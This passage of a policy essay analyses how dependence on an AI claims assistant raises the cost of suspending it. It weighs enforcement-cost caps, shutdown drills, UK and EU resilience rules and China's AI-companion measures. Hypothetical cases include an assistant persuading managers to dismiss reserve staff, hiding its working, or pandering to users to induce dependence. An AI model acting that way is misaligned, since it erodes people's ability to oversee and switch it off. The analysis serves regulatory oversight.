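Attempts to attribute the dependence in the claims office keep failing because no one knows what the managers would have done with a different assistant. A regulator can cap the total enforcement cost, whoever raised it, without knowing this.

### Why the source of the cost may not matter

Suppose the regulator suspects that the assistant has a dangerous fault. If the fault is real and the assistant keeps running, people will lose 1,000 (in thousands of dollars, as before), which a one-week suspension would prevent. The regulator should suspend the assistant if the probability of the fault, multiplied by 1,000, is greater than the enforcement cost. During the pilot, when that cost was 10, any probability above 1% justified a suspension. After a year, when the cost is 100, the probability must be above 10%. A 5% probability would therefore have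 justified suspending the assistant during the pilot but no longer does, whether the assistant talked the managers into dismissing the reserve clerks or they had planned it for years.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) raises a similar worry about governments. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the option of restraining advanced AI. Most concern computer chips, training methods or the spread of dangerous models, but one is society's dependence on AI. As the economy, the military and daily life come to rely on AI, the most visible harms of restraining it grow, even though Barnett expects the risks of carrying on to outweigh them. Barnett classes this dependence as difficult to reverse and thinks it would make the political influence of AI companies harder to resist. The argument applies regardless of who caused the dependence.

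Restraint here mainly means halting development of more capable AI, which is much less disruptive than switching off the AI that people already use. Barnett's plan would forbid training runs above a set amount of computing power but let existing systems keep running, which also makes it easier to accept politically. The insurer would keep its claims assistant and lose only future improvements. Investors who built data centres expecting better models would lose more, though that isn't dependence in the sense of needing a system to get work done.

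Dependence becomes a much larger obstacle if somebody has already trained a dangerous model, because governments then have to control who runs it. It would also matter if rival states trusted each other's monitoring so little that they had to power down their AI chips altogether. Barnett says nobody can identify the points of no return in advance and recommends acting early. This supports having a cap but doesn't help a regulator choose between 80 and 800.

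### Switching it off to see

A drill can test whether an office meets the cap, and Google's engineers already run similar drills on their own software. *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running reliable services, warns that users build on the performance they actually get, whatever the company has promised. Chubby, a service that much of Google's other software uses to coordinate its work, was down so rarely that engineers came to rely on it too heavily. Now, if a quarter passes with too few real failures, the engineers take Chubby offline on purpose, which exposes new dependencies soon after they appear.

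Regular drills in the claims office would also give the managers a financial reason to keep the reserve clerks. Dismissing them saves 104 a year but, once the other clerks' skills have faded, adds 50 to the loss from each one-week suspension. If the regulator suspends the assistant for a week every quarter, the added losses come to 200 a year, which is more than the dismissals save.

This is an expensive way to persuade the insurer. Even with the reserve clerks, four drills cost 200 a year (4 × 50) on top of the 104 in wages. Ordering the insurer to keep the clerks and checking with one drill a year would cost 154 (104 + 50). Shorter drills are cheaper but reveal less, since an office can get through a day without its assistant by leaving the files until the next day.

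A drill can also understate the cost, because managers know it is coming and may schedule it for a quiet week. If only one office takes part, it can also hire temporary clerks easily. In the earlier example, where all the assistants in a town stopped at once, an office with faded skills hired eight temporary clerks at $2,500 each and lost $100,000. If nobody else were hiring and each clerk cost only $500, the same office would lose $84,000. To measure the full loss, the regulator would have to suspend the assistant across the whole town, and few regulators would do that just to get a measurement.

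### A cap that the assistant cannot meet

Suppose the assistant must keep the enforcement cost within a cap of 80. Plain service has an enforcement cost of 70, so it complies even if the managers dismiss the reserve clerks. The insurer then buys two competitors and sends the assistant three times as many claims. If the enforcement cost rises in proportion, it reaches 210, which is over the cap.

The assistant has deceived nobody and still shows its working on every file. Better service would not help it stay within the limit of 80. Even if the insurer tripled its reserve staff instead of dismissing them, the total would be 3 × 40 = 120. With the reserve clerks gone, the assistant could comply only by refusing more than three fifths of the claims or by obstructing the insurer's growth, which is the same interference that the starting-state baseline rewards. Similarly, Google's engineers can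 set a target for how quickly a service responds, but not for how many requests arrive, because users decide that.

The regulator could let the cap grow with the volume of claims, so that the enlarged insurer may reach 240. Whether this is safe depends on the kind of fault that might require a suspension. If a faulty assistant does its damage by settling claims wrongly, three times as many claims mean three times the damage, or 3,000. The suspicion needed to justify a suspension is then 210 ÷ 3,000, or 7%, the same as before the insurer grew. But an assistant that might help criminals break into other companies' computers could do as much damage at a small insurer as at a large one. The loss then stays at 1,000, so the suspicion needed rises from 7% to 21%. A cap that grows with use therefore keeps suspension feasible only for faults whose damage grows at least as fast.

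### Giving the duty to the insurer

The enlarged office is a less awkward case if the cap applies to the insurer instead of the assistant. The insurer decided to grow, and it can slow down, keep more reserve clerks, rehearse shutdowns or divide the claims between the assistant and an older process. The supplier can help by making records easy to export and by keeping the service running during a handover. Only the regulator can see how many insurers rely on the same supplier.

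British banks and insurers already have a duty of this kind. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Operational resilience* (2022), guidance from one of their regulators, explains that every firm must set an *impact tolerance* for each important service. This is the greatest disruption the firm could tolerate, and it must include a length of time. A firm may set this limit by assuming a service is unavailable for, say, two days, judging the damage, and lengthening the period until the disruption would threaten the firm, an insurer's policyholders or, in some cases, the financial system. The firm must be able to stay within that tolerance in "severe but plausible scenarios", including when another company provides part of the service.

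Under the guidance, firms should set a tolerance without considering why the service stopped. Why the firm came to need the service doesn't matter either. An insurer can't excuse a breach by pointing out that its supplier encouraged it to dismiss staff.

A limit on disruption could backfire when the disruption is a deliberate suspension. An insurer that discovers a fault in its assistant might keep it running because switching it off would breach the tolerance. The Prudential Regulation Authority says that a tolerance should not force firms into inappropriate actions, and that continuing a service can be worse than suspending it, for instance when a firm can no longer trust the underlying data. Any cap on enforcement cost needs the same exception, or it will discourage the suspensions it is meant to keep possible.

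The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which applies to banks, insurers and other financial firms, deals more directly with dependence on technology suppliers, and four of its provisions are relevant here.

| Provision | What it does | Does it ask who caused the dependence? |
|---|---|---|
| **Exit strategies (Article 28)** | Requires tested plans for leaving any supplier that supports a critical or important function, without disrupting the business or harming clients | No |
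| **Concentration (Article 29)** | Makes firms consider, before they sign, whether a supplier would be hard to replace or already provides them with other such services | No |
| **Critical suppliers (Article 31)** | Places suppliers under European oversight according to how much the financial sector relies on them and how hard they are to replace | No |
| **Suspension (Article 42)** | Lets authorities, as a last resort, make firms suspend a critical supplier's service | No, although it matters whether the supplier ignored risks deliberately or through negligence |

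A supplier can be hard to replace because it is the only good one, its technology is proprietary, or moving the data would take too long. All of these count towards designation as a critical supplier, and the Act does not distinguish a supplier that locked in its customers from one that they all preferred. It also sets no maximum level of dependence. Article 29 requires a firm that finds a supplier hard to replace to weigh the alternatives, but the firm may still sign the contract.

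The power to suspend a service is weakest where dependence is greatest. Authorities must consider whether a suspension could interrupt a firm's business despite the firm's efforts to prevent this, and they must give firms enough time to use their exit plans. These limits are sensible when a supplier has been slow to fix its security. But if an AI system were doing serious harm, authorities would find it hardest to stop the suppliers whose customers depended on them most.

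Exit plans may not reduce dependence on AI in general. The European Union lets a firm plan to move its work back in-house or to another supplier, which could be the maker of a second AI assistant. Even moving the work in-house may not help, because a company that uses AI coding agents to build its own software owns the code but still depends on outside AI infrastructure (Klotz, 2026, *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*). To find out whether it could manage without AI, an insurer would have to rehearse its exit plan with all its AI systems switched off.

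### One limit for the assistant and another for the insurer

If only the insurer has a limit, the developer can hide the assistant's working and leave the insurer to deal with the consequences. The insurer can then keep its dependence below 80 only by keeping the reserve clerks, who cost 104 a year. If the assistant shows its working, the insurer can dismiss them and remain at 70, so it should be willing to pay up to 104 a year more for such an assistant. But it has to know about the difference when it buys, and many insurers would find out only after their clerks had lost the skill.

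A regulator could instead cap the assistant's attributable cost, compared with plain service, at 50 and the insurer's total cost at 80. The table shows both limits applied to six cases. The small insurer in the fourth row would face a cost of 10 under plain service and faces 70 with its current assistant.

| Case | Attributable cost | Total cost | Assistant's limit of 50 | Insurer's limit of 80 |
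|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Working hidden, clerks dismissed because of the advice** | 60 | 100 | Broken | Broken |
| **Working hidden, clerks dismissed regardless of the advice** | 30 | 100 | Met | Broken |
| **Plain service, clerks dismissed, use tripled** | 0 | 210 | Met | Broken |
| **Small insurer with a badly behaved assistant** | 60 | 70 | Broken | Met |
| **Working hidden, reserve clerks kept** | 10 | 50 | Met | Met |
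| **Plain service at 100 insurers, clerks dismissed** | 0 | 70 each | Met | Met |

The insurer's limit covers both the enlarged office and the office where the cost is 100 but the advice made no difference. In the second case, the regulator can act without determining what the managers were thinking. The assistant's limit protects the small insurer, whose total cost is too low to attract attention even though the assistant has multiplied it by seven.

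Both limits miss an assistant that erodes the other clerks' skills while the reserve clerks are still in place. The loss is only 50 for now, but it will jump to 100 if the reserve clerks leave, and retraining the others would take time. The regulator can detect this with a harsher drill, in which the reserve clerks also stay at home during the trial suspension. The office then loses 100 if the other clerks' skills have faded and 70 if they haven't, so a limit of 80 separates the two cases without any claim about what the managers would have done. The British requirement to plan for severe but plausible scenarios could justify such a drill, because an insurer that is thinking of dismissing the reserve clerks could plausibly lose them in the same week as the assistant.

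The two limits also miss the 100 insurers with plain service, because each insurer passes when checked on its own. Somebody has to watch the whole market, as European supervisors do when they count how many financial firms use a supplier and how large those firms are. Designating a supplier as critical brings it under closer oversight but doesn't stop it from taking on more customers.

Complying with one limit can also hide a breach of the other. Suppose the managers always wanted to dismiss the reserve clerks, and the assistant hides its working. Dismissing the clerks would raise the insurer's cost to 100 and break the insurer's limit, so the insurer keeps them and its cost stays at 50. Under plain service, the insurer would have dismissed them and its cost would have been 70. The attributable cost is therefore zero, and the assistant complies with its own limit. But the insurer pays the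 clerks 104 a year to make up for what the assistant did to its staff. If the regulator counts that payroll and expects one suspension a year, the comparison becomes 154 against 70, and the assistant is over its limit again.

That correction again depends on knowing what the managers would have done under plain service. It is simpler to replace the assistant's numerical limit with a rule about conduct, such as a duty to show its working. The insurer's limit already guards against a high total, so the assistant's rule doesn't need to be numerical.

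### China's rules on human-like AI services

China has combined rules on conduct with duties that apply whoever is responsible for the dependence. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies issued interim measures, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), which took effect on 15 July 2026. The measures cover services, such as AI companions, that imitate a human personality to offer the public continuing emotional interaction.

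Two of the articles concern the provider's conduct. Article 8 forbids a service to pander to users so much that it induces emotional dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships. To prove a breach, the authorities would have to show that the pandering caused the dependence and that the dependence caused the damage, which is much the same attribution as in the claims office. Article 10 forbids providers to design a service with the goal of replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology or leading them into dependence. A provider could break it before anyone had become dependent, and it is easier to apply than Article 8 where the provider's plans are on record.

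Article 18 applies regardless of what caused the dependence. When a provider finds that a user shows signs of excessive dependence or addiction, it must remind that user, with a pop-up window or something equally prominent, that an AI is generating the content. It must also give every user a reminder about the time after each two hours of continuous use. A lonely person who sought a companion gets the same reminders as someone who stayed because the service flattered them. For minors, Article 14 bans virtual partners and relatives outright, so nobody has to show that a child became dependent. Article 19 requires services to offer an easy way to exit and forbids them from continuing a conversation after the user has asked to stop.

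*价值嵌入与程序防御* (Xin, 2026) compares laws in New York and California with the draft of the Chinese measures, and describes the American states as more inclined to leave the matter to users. In Xin's account, the American laws treat the extent of an intimate relationship with an AI as the user's own decision, with consequences the user bears, and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide and self-harm. The user's choice mostly ends the provider's responsibility. The Chinese draft treats users in such relationships as vulnerable and makes the provider respond to the dependence even if the user chose it.

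The measures require only a modest response. The Cyberspace Administration of China sets no maximum for dependence, so a user is allowed to become completely dependent on a companion as long as the reminders appear. People who make many short visits never see the two-hour reminder. Providers must give notice before they close a service, or announce the closure promptly if they can't, and must restrict or suspend a service that turns out to pose a major safety risk. But the measures contain nothing as specific as the European exit plans to make a suspension bearable for people who rely on the service.

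The penalties are also small. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the highest fine at 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000, for violations that endanger life and health and do actual harm. The authorities can also order a provider to stop the service, which is a stronger threat, but doing so would harm every dependent user at once.

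The measures also exclude work assistants, customer service and educational tools unless they involve continuing emotional interaction. An assistant that only settles insurance claims would not be covered, however much the insurer came to depend on it.
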